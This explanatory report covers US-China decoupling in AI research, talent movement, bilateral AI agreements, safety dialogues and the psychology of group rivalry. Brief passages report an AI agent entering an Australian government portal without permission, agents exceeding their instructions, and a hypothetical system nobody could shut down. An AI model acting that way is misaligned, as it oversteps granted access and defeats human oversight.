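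Collaboration between American and Chinese researchers has fallen back towards its 2005 level, relative to how much the two countries publish. *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling*, from the Australian security think tank ASPI, covers more than 7 million papers in 74 technologies, not just AI. It measures the intensity of collaboration by dividing the countries' joint output by the geometric mean of their total outputs (the square root of their product). If each country publishes 100 papers and they write 10 together, the intensity is 10%. If each later publishes 400 and they write 20 together, the intensity falls to 5%, even though they write twice as many joint papers. In 2016 nearly half of China's international collaborations involved American scientists, and now slightly more than a quarter do.

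AI research in the United States and China was already growing apart before the security policies that the United States adopted from 2018. In *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026) compared actual co-authorship with random networks in which each country keeps, on average, its real number of partners and joint papers. The number of US-Chinese AI papers rose between 2000 and 2021, but it fell increasingly short of the number expected from the random networks.

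*The Securitization of Science* (2026) gives another reason to doubt that security rules were the main cause. Between 2018 and 2022, the share of Chinese papers with a foreign co-author fell in all 20 fields it examined, by 2.7 percentage points in engineering and 17.3 in psychology. If security rules were the main cause, the share should have fallen more in engineering than in psychology. The paper puts more weight on China's growing ability to do research alone. That can't be the whole explanation either, because ASPI finds that China's ties with Pakistan and Saudi Arabia strengthened while those with the United States weakened.

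Other countries have moved in different directions. In Gallo and colleagues' data, Britain and Germany moved closer to the United States and away from China, while India, South Korea and Singapore moved closer to China and away from the United States. France, Canada and Japan were among six countries that moved closer to both, so ideas can still pass between the two rivals through them.

Researchers also learn from rivals by reading their work. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent geographical biases in global scientific collaboration and citations*, studied 39 million papers in all fields from 2000 to 2022. After allowing for distance and for how much research each city produces, they found that Chinese papers tended to cite American work far more than the reverse, and that American papers showed almost no tendency to cite Chinese work. *AI Patents in the United States and China*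 (2026) finds that Chinese AI patents cite American AI patents more heavily than other Chinese patents do. The data on paper citations end in 2022, before Chinese language models became popular abroad, so Americans may be reading more Chinese AI research now.

### Where Chinese researchers work

In September 2026, the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* traced 10,280 of the 25,677 NeurIPS 2025 authors and compared them with a smaller sample from 2022. It counts researchers as Chinese if they earned their first degree in China.

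| | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All authors: work in the United States | 46% | 34% |
| All authors: work in China | 27% | 41% |
| All authors: took their first degree in China | 46% | 57% |
| Authors with a Chinese first degree: work in China | 57% | 69% |

Although the American share fell, the number of authors working in the United States rose because the conference grew so much. It had only 9,617 authors in 2022, according to Hindustan Times' *The two-horse AI talent race*. If the samples are representative, the number working in the United States roughly doubled, from about 4,400 to 8,700, while the number in China quadrupled, from about 2,600 to 10,500. The samples may not be fully representative, since Carnegie could place only people whose education and jobs appear in online profiles.

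NeurIPS is also an imperfect guide to who builds frontier models, because American labs now keep so much of their work secret. Those labs still depend on Chinese talent. An analysis by The Economist found that 15% of the people credited on GPT-5 had a degree from a Chinese university, according to 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026).

Few established researchers have left the United States. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, tracked 100 researchers with first degrees from China who were at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still there, 10 had moved to Chinese institutions and three were elsewhere. One of the 10 was Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot AI, the maker of the Kimi models.

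The bigger change is among Chinese researchers who never come to the United States, or who return home after earning a degree abroad. The Economist reports that the share of Chinese NeurIPS authors with foreign graduate degrees who were back in China rose from 12% in 2019 to 28% in 2025.

Carnegie thinks researchers stay in China because its AI industry offers more jobs and because American visas are harder to get. Since 2020 an American order has barred entry to some Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support China's military. Damien Ma, who led the Carnegie study, wants the government to repeal it. He also says Chinese AI salaries are now fairly close to Silicon Valley's, according to InfoCom's *Η Κίνα ξεπερνά τις ΗΠΑ στην απασχόληση κορυφαίων ερευνητών AI* (2026). Repeal might therefore bring back fewer people than it would have a few years ago. However,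 IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* points out that many people in the sample chose where to study years ago, and the effects of the latest American restrictions may not have appeared yet.

China also restricts movement. InfoCom reports that new rules let the government bar citizens from leaving the country for months or years if they break export controls in a way that threatens China's industrial or technological security.

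### The China Initiative

The US Justice Department started the China Initiative in 2018 to catch people stealing trade secrets for China. In practice it mostly prosecuted academics who had failed to disclose Chinese ties when applying for federal grants, and many of the cases collapsed. The department ended the programme in 2022.

In a 2021 survey that Sheehan and Zhuang cite, 42% of university researchers who identified as Chinese felt that the US government had racially profiled them. *Caught in the Crossfire* (2022) reports that a majority of the Chinese-origin scientists it surveyed feared investigation. Some were thinking of leaving the country, and others, especially in engineering and computer science, considered no longer applying for federal grants. People with strong feelings are more likely to answer such surveys, and some who consider leaving will stay.

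Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science*, compared 6,926 US-based scientists who had written at least three papers with Chinese colleagues between 2009 and 2013 to 13,685 similar scientists whose foreign co-authors all came from other countries. The two groups' funding and careers had looked similar before 2019. Afterwards, those with Chinese co-authors received 17.5% less federal funding a year than the comparison group. By the end of 2021, 8% of them had stopped publishing, compared with 5% of the others. Asian scientists made up 56% of the group with Chinese co-authors but 64% of those in the group who stopped publishing.

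Many scientists responded by changing subject. Gang Chen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, whom prosecutors charged in 2021 before dropping the case, moved from semiconductors to fluid dynamics. On average, changing subject reduced the loss of funding, but it did not significantly protect Asian scientists or those early in their careers.

The study measures the overall effect of worsening relations and can't separate the effect of the China Initiative from that of visa rules or the pandemic, which probably disrupted work with China more than work with most other countries. It also doesn't show whether agencies turned these scientists down or the scientists stopped applying. It is still the best evidence that the tension had effects beyond frightening people.

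The effects of the China Initiative may have outlasted it. Ren Mengye, a computer scientist at New York University, told The Wire China that people worry about "whether they should even give a talk at Chinese universities". Members of Congress want to revive the programme. In May 2026 some also introduced a bill to bar researchers from using federal money to work with blacklisted Chinese institutions or people, according to *Science Decoupling Hurts Human Progress* (2026), an opinion article in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily. The ban would cover co-writing papers, sharing data and jointly supervising students.

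### Four days at NeurIPS

On March 23, 2026, the organisers of NeurIPS published a handbook that appeared to ban papers from any institution under US sanctions. The handbook linked to a broad government database that lists dozens of Chinese entities, including Huawei and the AI company SenseTime. The China Association for Science and Technology accused the conference of "injecting political hegemony into academic exchange", according to The Star's *China tech groups call for boycott of top AI conference* (2026), and two other Chinese scientific bodies also told their members to stay away.

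Four days after publishing the handbook, the organisers apologised. They said they had misunderstood their lawyers and linked to the wrong list, and that the rules they had to follow were much narrower. According to Dagens' *China boycotts US AI conference*, the China Computer Federation accepted this and dropped its boycott, but CAST did not. It stopped paying for researchers to attend and said it would not count papers at NeurIPS 2026 when judging scientists' work.

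The harm from the mistake lasted longer than four days. Some Chinese researchers told The Wire China that they or their colleagues might not submit papers, for fear of looking politically unreliable at home. Chinese scientific bodies also began asking how domestic conferences could compete with NeurIPS. They had good reason to think this was possible, since China had overtaken the United States in papers at the previous NeurIPS.

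### Should governments limit joint research?

Supporters of limits worry that China will use what its researchers learn abroad to strengthen its military or overtake American companies. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, for example, describes Australian universities that worked with the Chinese military, often through universities that looked civilian and sometimes with Australian government grants. A scientist can't easily check what a partner's employer does with the results.

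DeepSeek, whose cheap and capable models surprised American companies in early 2025, is another example. According to Fortune, the Hoover Institution studied the people behind the company's five main papers and found that about a quarter had studied or worked at American institutions. Most of those had returned to China, which Hoover calls a "one-way knowledge transfer". Roughly three quarters had no such experience, so tighter visa rules might have slowed DeepSeek without stopping it. Those rules would also have kept out some of the people who stay in the United States. Carnegie finds 30 researchers with Chinese first degrees working in the United States for every one with an American first degree working in China.

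Opponents of broad limits argue that the United States now has more to learn from China. The Quincy Institute's *U.S.–China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads* warns that cutting ties would leave Americans knowing less about what Chinese scientists can do. *China and the US produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together* finds that joint papers have more influence than papers either country produces alone. Some of that advantage may exist because strong researchers find foreign partners more easily, rather than because collaboration improves their work.

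Wagner and Simon (2026) propose "smart openness", which would replace general suspicion with clear rules about which research is sensitive. This seems a better response to the evidence from the China Initiative. Under a rule against working with military laboratories, scientists know what to avoid, but a scientist who fears investigation because of a Chinese name can't prevent it by choosing a safer subject.

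### Why Chinese labs give models away

Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot publish the weights of many of their models, partly for business reasons. A foreign company that wouldn't send its data to a Chinese server may be willing to run a Chinese model on its own computers. This also helps Chinese developers who are short of advanced chips because of American export controls, since the users supply the computing power. Alibaba also rents out computing power, so a popular free model can bring it paying customers. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that secrecy gives only a temporary advantage and that openness helps attract talented staff.

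Open-weight models spread knowledge between the two countries even when people can't travel between them. Sheehan and Zhuang report that many American startups build on Kimi or Alibaba's Qwen because they are cheap and perform well. Qwen also appears in 63 NeurIPS 2025 papers with authors at American organisations. Yang Zhilin took a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University before founding Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes Kimi, so Americans who use Kimi may be benefiting from some of what he learned in the United States. However, American labs accuse Chinese labs of taking more than they give, and have cooperated to detect distillation of their models.

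On October 16, 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. The draft would cover deploying a restricted model overseas, but not letting foreigners use one through a website, app or programming interface, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Technology that is already public through papers or open-source releases would be exempt, and new open-source exports would get simpler licensing. China's commerce ministry says most AI technology will remain freely exportable and that one aim of the controls is to prevent misuse. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

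The draft therefore wouldn't withdraw any model that people can already download. Its effect on future models depends on how officials use the licences. They could approve open releases as a formality, or hold back the most capable models and keep the best Chinese work in China.

### Scientists who still meet

Some researchers have kept working together on the dangers of AI. The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together senior scientists from China and the West. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, they agreed on "red lines" that no AI system should cross, such as copying or improving itself without human approval, or helping to build weapons of mass destruction. The signatories included three winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour: Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, who is based at Tsinghua University in Beijing. At later meetings in Venice and Shanghai,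 participants called for ways to verify that developers respect such limits.

The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) came out of a meeting of more than 100 people from 11 countries, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Tsinghua and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. They divided safety research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling systems after release. They also looked for subjects on which competitors could safely work together, much as rival aircraft makers share information about accidents.

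Neither text binds a government or a lab, and their effects are hard to trace. Two months after the Beijing meeting, the Chinese developer Zhipu joined the Seoul pledge on safety frameworks, but governments had organised that summit separately. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*, a student essay, argues that joint research on governing AI intensified even as official cooperation broke down. Unofficial talks have continued, and ECNS's *Shifting tech landscape* (2026), from Chinese state media, lists AI safety among their recent subjects. These talks are inexpensive to hold and reveal few secrets, so they can continue through tensions that would end a joint laboratory.

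## What have the American and Chinese governments agreed on?

In 2026 the American and Chinese governments agreed to talk about the risks of AI and to warn each other of serious incidents. According to the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, their leaders also agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions. Neither government has promised to slow AI development, limit what its companies build or let inspectors in.

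| Date | What they agreed | Form |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Humans, not AI, control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Understanding between Presidents Biden and Xi, without inspections |
| May 2026 | To hold a formal dialogue on AI | China's foreign ministry announced it after President Trump visited Beijing |
| September 2026 | To exchange views on AI's risks and benefits, and open a channel for incidents | Each government published its own statement |
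| November 2026 | Humans take part in major military decisions | Bessent described it in a television interview |

### The September summit

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes two almost identical texts from Xi's three-day state visit to Washington. In them, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue, with the next exchange in November, and to set up a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. Both were part of a larger package that included lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction.

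The texts use different names for the technology. Trump prefers "super intelligence", and the White House announced that both leaders had agreed to use the term. The Chinese text still uses "AI", and China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* The name matters little, but the discrepancy is a reason to be careful when only one government has reported an agreement.

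Neither government has explained publicly what counts as an incident. Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that, before the summit, the United States had proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is also unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

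A channel like this could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal without permission. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese military network, Chinese officials might mistake it for an attack by the US government. US officials could quickly call to explain what had happened and how the company was stopping it. But they could say the same thing if they had ordered the attack, so they would need to offer some evidence, such as records of what the agent did.

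Governments can also share only what they know. The British think tank Chatham House notes that governments often lack the legal authority to make AI companies disclose information. American officials might therefore learn of an accident too late to warn anyone.

The channel doesn't limit what either country develops, and Trump didn't want it to. Before the summit, he wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said afterwards that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating. The two governments also agreed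 to speed up work on crisis communication between their armed forces.

Mutual suspicion helps explain why the two governments agreed on so little. Earlier in September, Trump had called fears about AI a "sick conspiracy" to help China win the race, while Chinese state media called Amodei's warnings "fearmongering" meant to help the United States. Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese commentators also claimed Washington wanted talks because it was afraid of losing. The two governments can still exchange warnings despite this distrust, because a country loses much less by warning a dishonest rival than by slowing down for it.

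### Humans in military decisions

Trump and Xi met again for about an hour in Shenzhen on November 19, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Bessent had said that the meeting would advance the AI dialogue. It is unclear whether officials also held a separate session that month.

The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reported that no written statement released after the talks mentioned this. Xi's published remarks are compatible with Bessent's account, but they are more general and don't confirm it. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi said the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control.

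Bessent also described the understanding in two ways, both quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He first said that humans should take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". If an officer ordered an attack and drones then chose their own targets, this would satisfy the second version, because a human launched the operation, but probably not the first.

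Even a human who approves every target may not have much control. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments define which decisions people must make. He says China's army wants AI to help it make decisions faster than its enemies. He also thinks researchers haven't worked out in enough detail how an AI error might start or prolong a war.

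The 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons was easier to accept than the November one. It covers a single decision that neither leader would want to hand to software, so both can keep the promise without giving up much. In ordinary combat, an army that waits for human approval may lose to one that doesn't, and neither side can easily tell whether a person or a program chose the other's targets. The November understanding covers more, but these problems would make it harder to keep.

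The AI promises may also depend heavily on Trump and Xi personally. Trump told Xi that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that the two governments agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship. They could use that plan to put the AI promises in writing.

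The leaders' next chance to reach an agreement is the summit of the G20, a group of large economies, in Miami on December 14–15. Trump expects Xi to attend, according to Argumenty i Fakty's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). The United States, which is hosting, has asked the G20 not to govern AI, so any new agreement is more likely to come from a meeting between the two presidents than from the group.

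### Chip controls in the same week

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips. The new rules cover remote access, to keep Chinese companies that can't import a chip from renting time on one in another country's data centre. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected.

The most advanced Nvidia chip that Chinese companies can buy is the H200, which is a step below Nvidia's best and requires an American licence. Bessent said Chinese companies were ordering few H200s because China was trying to build its own chips, though he thought China was probably many years behind.

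Bessent saw no conflict between the restrictions and the talks. He said American labs had to stay ahead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. A week before Shenzhen, he had said the two countries should "harbour no illusions" about their differences on AI, according to Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026). Werbach notes in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* (2025) that Xi has likewise urged China to "take the lead and win advantages" in AI.

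Chip controls appeal to the United States because they don't depend on trusting China. But they give Chinese officials a reason to suspect that safety talks are another way to hold their country back. He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told Global Times that Washington needed to take concrete steps to deal with the problems it had introduced.

The controls could also make a future agreement harder to verify. New chips are fairly easy to track only while TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced ones. Chinese commentators expect further restrictions to push their country's firms towards self-sufficiency. If those firms succeed, outsiders will know less about how much computing power China has.

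### What can rivals discuss safely?

Bessent expected the two governments to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Whether that would help a rival build better AI depends on what they exchange. Bucknall and colleagues judge possible joint work by four risks:

- It could make AI more capable everywhere.
- It could improve the rival's AI in particular.
- It could expose other secrets, such as weaknesses in a country's computer networks.
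- It could give the rival an opportunity to do harm, for instance by planting a backdoor.

They then rate four areas of research:

| Area | More capable AI everywhere | Help for the rival | Exposed secrets | Opportunity for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluation | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
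| Shared infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

These ratings are the researchers' own judgement. The researchers don't claim to have found the best areas for cooperation, because the ratings leave out the benefits. Protocols have the lowest risk in every column, but the two sides might not learn much from writing down what both already know.

A protocol for reporting AI incidents would be useful immediately. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that countries agree on what counts as an incident, how serious one must be before someone reports it, and who should receive the report. The September channel requires agreement on all three, which the governments could reach without revealing anything about their models.

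Rivals can limit what they reveal when verifying each other's claims by agreeing in advance on what inspectors may examine. Under the Open Skies Treaty, for example, countries may fly over one another's territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. A greater worry is that a country helping to design the inspection technology might hide a flaw that lets it cheat later. Developers could publish the design and pay outsiders to find such flaws. Checks built into chips are also difficult because designing them may require detailed knowledge of the hardware, which the United States is trying to keep from China.

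The risk of cooperating on tests of AI models depends on what the tests measure. Two governments can compare ways of measuring how often a model gives false or biased answers without revealing much. Testing whether a model can help someone attack a power grid or make a biological weapon requires knowledge that governments keep secret, and the testing techniques can also help a rival. Bessent's exchange would therefore be safest if officials discussed when to test and who should do it, while each government kept its most sensitive tests secret.

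The safest subjects may not be the most important ones. Werbach argues that many dangerous uses of AI, such as finding unknown flaws in software or persuading people to become spies, also have military or intelligence value. Both countries would like to stop criminals from using AI in these ways, but neither is likely to give up doing so itself.

### Locks on nuclear weapons

In the early 1960s, the United States shared the permissive action link, a lock that guards nuclear weapons against unauthorised use, with the Soviet Union. Both countries wanted to avoid an accidental war, and the lock doesn't make a bomb more powerful. Governments also want to control their own weapons, so the Americans had little need to check that the Soviets would use what they had learned.

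AI differs from this case in several ways. Nobody has invented a lock that reliably keeps an advanced AI agent within its instructions, as the incidents of 2026 showed. Many existing safety methods would also help a rival compete if they were shared. Governments owned their nuclear weapons and could order their armed forces to install the locks, but private companies own most advanced AI models, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can try to remove its safeguards.

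The closest equivalent may be a method for noticing that an agent has exceeded its instructions and shutting it down. Each government would want its own country's developers to use it, even if the other country's didn't. But an agent that is easier to control is also easier to sell or to use in war, so even this method would probably be harder to share than a lock.

Sharing the locks also didn't limit how many weapons either country built. A better precedent for an agreement that sets limits is the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. It helped the two governments make progress on arms control. However, progress in software is much harder to spot than an underground explosion, which scientists can detect from far away.

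### Safety institutes

Some governments already test AI models together, but mostly without China. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which links government bodies that study advanced AI, first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members tried out a joint test using software from Britain and Singapore. China was not a founding member, but it set up a counterpart to the members' institutes in 2025.

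The network is still active, but it has dropped "safety" from its name and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The Trump administration also removed the word from the American institute's name in 2025, calling it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In May 2026 the administration did the same for a related consortium, which had grown to about 280 organisations, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*.

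The new names reflect a change in priorities, but testing continues. MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* (2026) reports that the American centre is still the federal body responsible for evaluating frontier models, and that the consortium has a group working on chemical and biological security. Werbach writes that the administration has narrowed the institutes' work to cybersecurity and alignment, where failures could threaten national security. China also has an interest in preventing such failures, so the narrower agenda may still allow cooperation, although both countries have a lot to hide in cybersecurity.

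*AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (Finlay, 2026) recommends that governments strengthen the network and connect it to the United Nations' scientific panel on AI. That could give China a larger part in the work, since all 193 UN members established the panel. But it could put off the Trump administration, which objects to anything that looks like global governance.

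### Could they make a binding agreement?

Before the September summit, Chatham House judged enforceable agreements on AI "politically untenable" for both countries. It argues that the United States has no reason to restrict its companies through a treaty when it can regulate them at home, and that China can't accept inspections that would give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training methods. None of the 2026 agreements has an enforcement mechanism, which is consistent with this view.

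Neither obstacle has to be permanent. American law can't make a Chinese lab more careful, so the United States would have a reason to negotiate if its officials became worried enough about an accident in China. Inspectors can count chips without access to a model's weights, and they may not need the weights to check how much computing power a lab used for training. China might still refuse inspections, since visitors to a data centre could learn about its hardware and security.

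Chatham House thinks lasting rules may come only after a crisis, when doing nothing is clearly worse than cooperating. That could be too late if the crisis were an AI system that nobody could shut down. A smaller accident might bring the two governments together, or make each blame the other. If they agreed beforehand on what to report and what evidence to provide, they could more easily find out what had happened before deciding how to respond.

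## How does belonging to a group affect cooperation with rivals?

People tend to treat members of their own group, the in-group, better than members of an out-group, even when researchers have only just made up the groups. Groups also tend to compete harder than individuals do in the same game. This matters for AI because companies and states make most of the important decisions.

### Groups made up on the spot

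In *Social categorization and intergroup behaviour*, Tajfel, Billig and colleagues (1971) tested whether people would favour their own group when they had no quarrel with the other group and nothing to gain. They asked boys aged 14 and 15 to guess how many dots were on a screen, or to choose between paintings by Klee and Kandinsky. They told each boy that his answers had determined his group, but they had actually assigned the groups at random. None of the boys knew who else was in his group.

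Each boy then divided money between anonymous members of the two groups. Suppose he could give 19 points to someone in his own group and 25 to someone in the other, or 7 to his own and 1 to the other. The first option gives both recipients more, but only the second gives his own group more than the other. *Minimal Group Effect*, by Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas, reports that the boys consistently favoured their own group, even when this reduced the combined total.

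*Manufacturing Pessimism*, a critique of social psychology, objects that this design removes the usual reasons for giving someone more, such as need or merit. People who have only a group label may use it because they think the researchers expect them to.

The effect has still been found well beyond English schoolboys. In *Cognitive processes of ingroup favoritism across 20 countries* (Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup, 2025), 1,850 people chose between keeping more for themselves and giving up a little so that someone else got much more. The odds of a generous choice were 4.6 times as high when the other person was in their own group. For example, someone who is generous to outsiders 20% of the time would be generous to insiders about 53% of the time. People favoured insiders in every country, though by very different amounts. These groups were not quite minimal, because each participant had first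 competed against an out-group member for a bonus. The Psychological Science Accelerator's *PSA008* is a plan for a larger test, with more than 200 people in each of more than 50 countries.

How much people favour their own group also depends on the situation. Pechar and Kranton (2017), in *Moderators of Intergroup Discrimination in the Minimal Group Paradigm*, reviewed experiments since 1970. Favouritism tended to be stronger when people believed they had chosen their group or would share its fate, and when researchers prompted them to think about loyalty or competition. It was weaker when researchers emphasised equality.

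### Helping insiders or harming outsiders

In a 2014 meta-analysis, Daniel Balliet, Junhui Wu and Carsten De Dreu combined the results of many cooperation experiments. People cooperated more with members of their own group than with outsiders, by an average of 0.32 standard deviations, a small to medium effect. If half of people cooperated with outsiders, a difference of this size would mean a little over 60% cooperated with members of their own group.

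The difference was 0.42 in games such as the prisoner's dilemma, where each player's result depends on what the other does, but only 0.19 in games where one person decides how much to give another. It was also larger when both players knew each other's group. People therefore seem to favour insiders partly because they expect insiders to cooperate in return.

Balliet, Wu and De Dreu found that people cooperate more with insiders than with outsiders because they want to help insiders, not because they want to harm outsiders. Romano, Balliet and colleagues (2017) reached a similar conclusion in *Parochial trust and cooperation across 17 societies*, as did Doğan, Glowacki and Rusch (2022) in *Are strangers just enemies you have not yet met?*, a study of groups in Ethiopia, some hostile to one another. This is fairly encouraging for cooperation between rivals, because people who merely prefer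 their own side may still accept a deal that benefits both.

*Individuals prefer to harm their own group rather than help an opposing group* (Gershon and Fridman, 2022) found that people who had to either hurt their own side or help the other would rather hurt their own. A safety agreement usually helps the rival too, so some people might reject one even if their own side would lose as a result.

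People may also cooperate less with members of another group than with people whose group they don't know, as players did in *Ingroup Favoritism and Outgroup Non-Cooperation in a Stag Hunt Coordination Game*. Distrust alone can ruin cooperation in a stag hunt, so reminding two players that they belong to different groups might be enough to stop them from cooperating.

### When groups face groups

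Chester Insko, John Schopler and their colleagues compared how individuals and groups played games such as the prisoner's dilemma. Wildschut, Pinter and colleagues reviewed 130 such comparisons in *Beyond the Group Mind* and found that groups were generally more competitive than individuals. Psychologists call this the discontinuity effect.

One cause may be pressure from a player's own side. Wildschut, van Horen and Hart (2015), in *Accountability Accentuates Interindividual-Intergroup Discontinuity by Enforcing Parochialism*, had 236 women students play one round of the prisoner's dilemma. Each player first talked for a minute by video with the person she was playing against. Some students played for themselves, while others belonged to teams of three that would share their winnings. The researchers also told some players that they would meet the two people on their side of the room afterwards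 to discuss what they had done. These are the shares who chose to compete:

| | Playing for herself | Playing for a team |
|---|---|---|
| Expected to discuss her choice | 14% | 50% |
| Expected her choice to stay private | 17% | 26% |

The difference between individuals and teams was statistically significant only among players who expected to discuss their choices. About half of the team players thought their teammates wanted them to compete. The extra effect of having to answer to a team was barely significant (*p* = 0.041), but the researchers cite earlier experiments in which group leaders also competed more when they had to answer to their members.

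Company executives and heads of government answer to shareholders or voters. Wildschut, van Horen and Hart also cite research on bargaining in which negotiators who answered to a group made fewer concessions and were less likely to reach a deal. Private talks could relieve some of this pressure, though the people each negotiator represents might later reject the deal. A wider audience can encourage cooperation instead. In the 17-society study, people concerned about their reputation cooperated more with both insiders and outsiders.

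Groups may also compete because they trust each other less than individuals do, or because members encourage one another to go for the larger payoff. Inspections can reduce distrust, but penalties are needed to deter groups from competing out of greed.

In *Power effects on interindividual and intergroup competition*, Wildschut and Insko (2025) tested 398 students and again found that groups competed more than individuals. Players with more power than their opponents also competed more than weaker or equal ones, whether they played alone or for a group. Fear is unlikely to explain this, since powerful players have less reason to be afraid.

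### A larger "us"

Samuel Gaertner and John Dovidio proposed that if people favour members of their own group, getting two groups to think of themselves as one should lead each to treat the other better. In a 1989 experiment with two colleagues, they formed small groups of students, then brought the groups together in pairs. They used seating and names to make each pair feel either like one group or like two. Students who felt like one group rated the former outsiders more favourably. The experiment doesn't show that the students would have given up money for one another, because giving a good rating required no sacrifice.

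A common identity can also backfire if people feel that their own group is disappearing. In 2000 Matthew Hornsey and Michael Hogg studied Australian humanities students and maths and science students. Bias between the two groups was strongest when the researchers emphasised only that the students all attended the same university. It was weaker when they also emphasised the students' own subjects. People seem more willing to join a larger group if they can keep their place in the smaller one.

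Belonging to the same group doesn't necessarily make people compete less. Romano, Gross and De Dreu (2024), in *The nasty neighbor effect in humans*, gave 12,863 people from 51 countries ten units of money each. An attacker could spend some of it to try to take what a defender had left, and the defender could spend some to prevent this. Any money spent this way was lost, so the pair would have kept the most if neither had spent anything. People spent about a third of a unit more on attacking compatriots than on attacking foreigners or strangers. They also spent more on defending against compatriots, though the difference was slightly smaller. The researchers had predicted that people would fight less with their compatriots.

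In a follow-up study in Britain, people trusted compatriots more with their money in one game but attacked them more in another. In 2025, psychologists at the University of Cologne found that people from 25 countries shared more with those whose cultures they saw as similar to their own, but that people in a contest fought harder against rivals from similar cultures. A common identity may therefore help cooperation more when rivals can create something together than when they are fighting over a single prize.

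Some group boundaries make no difference to cooperation on average. *Conflicting identities and cooperation between groups* describes a prisoner's dilemma among people from different centres of a mentoring programme. Of these people, 16% cooperated more with players from their own centre, 16% cooperated less, and 68% did the same either way.

### Problems that neither side can solve alone

In 1954 Muzafer Sherif and his colleagues ran a summer camp at Robbers Cave State Park in Oklahoma. They divided 22 boys into two groups, the Rattlers and the Eagles, and had them compete for prizes. The boys burned flags, raided cabins and fought. According to *From Interpersonal Conflict to Group Identity*, the groups had begun insulting each other even before the contests.

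Eating together did not make the groups friendlier, and they threw food at each other. They became friendlier after Sherif gave them problems they had to solve together, such as finding a fault in the water supply and pulling a truck that wouldn't start. By the end, they chose to share a bus home.

Robbers Cave is weak evidence because it had few participants, all boys from similar backgrounds, and no comparison group. In *The Lost Boys* (2018), the psychologist Gina Perry describes a camp that Sherif ran a year earlier and then abandoned. The boys there had made friends before he divided them, and they refused to turn on each other even when staff tried to provoke them. Perry also argues that the staff at Robbers Cave encouraged hostility.

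The failed camp suggests that competition for prizes doesn't always break existing friendships. The successful one suggests that a shared problem can help rivals cooperate, at least when both sides can see the problem and tell when it is solved. A common opponent can also unite rivals, as distillation by Chinese companies did for American labs, but this may only replace the conflict between them with a conflict against the opponent.

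### The Wall Street Game

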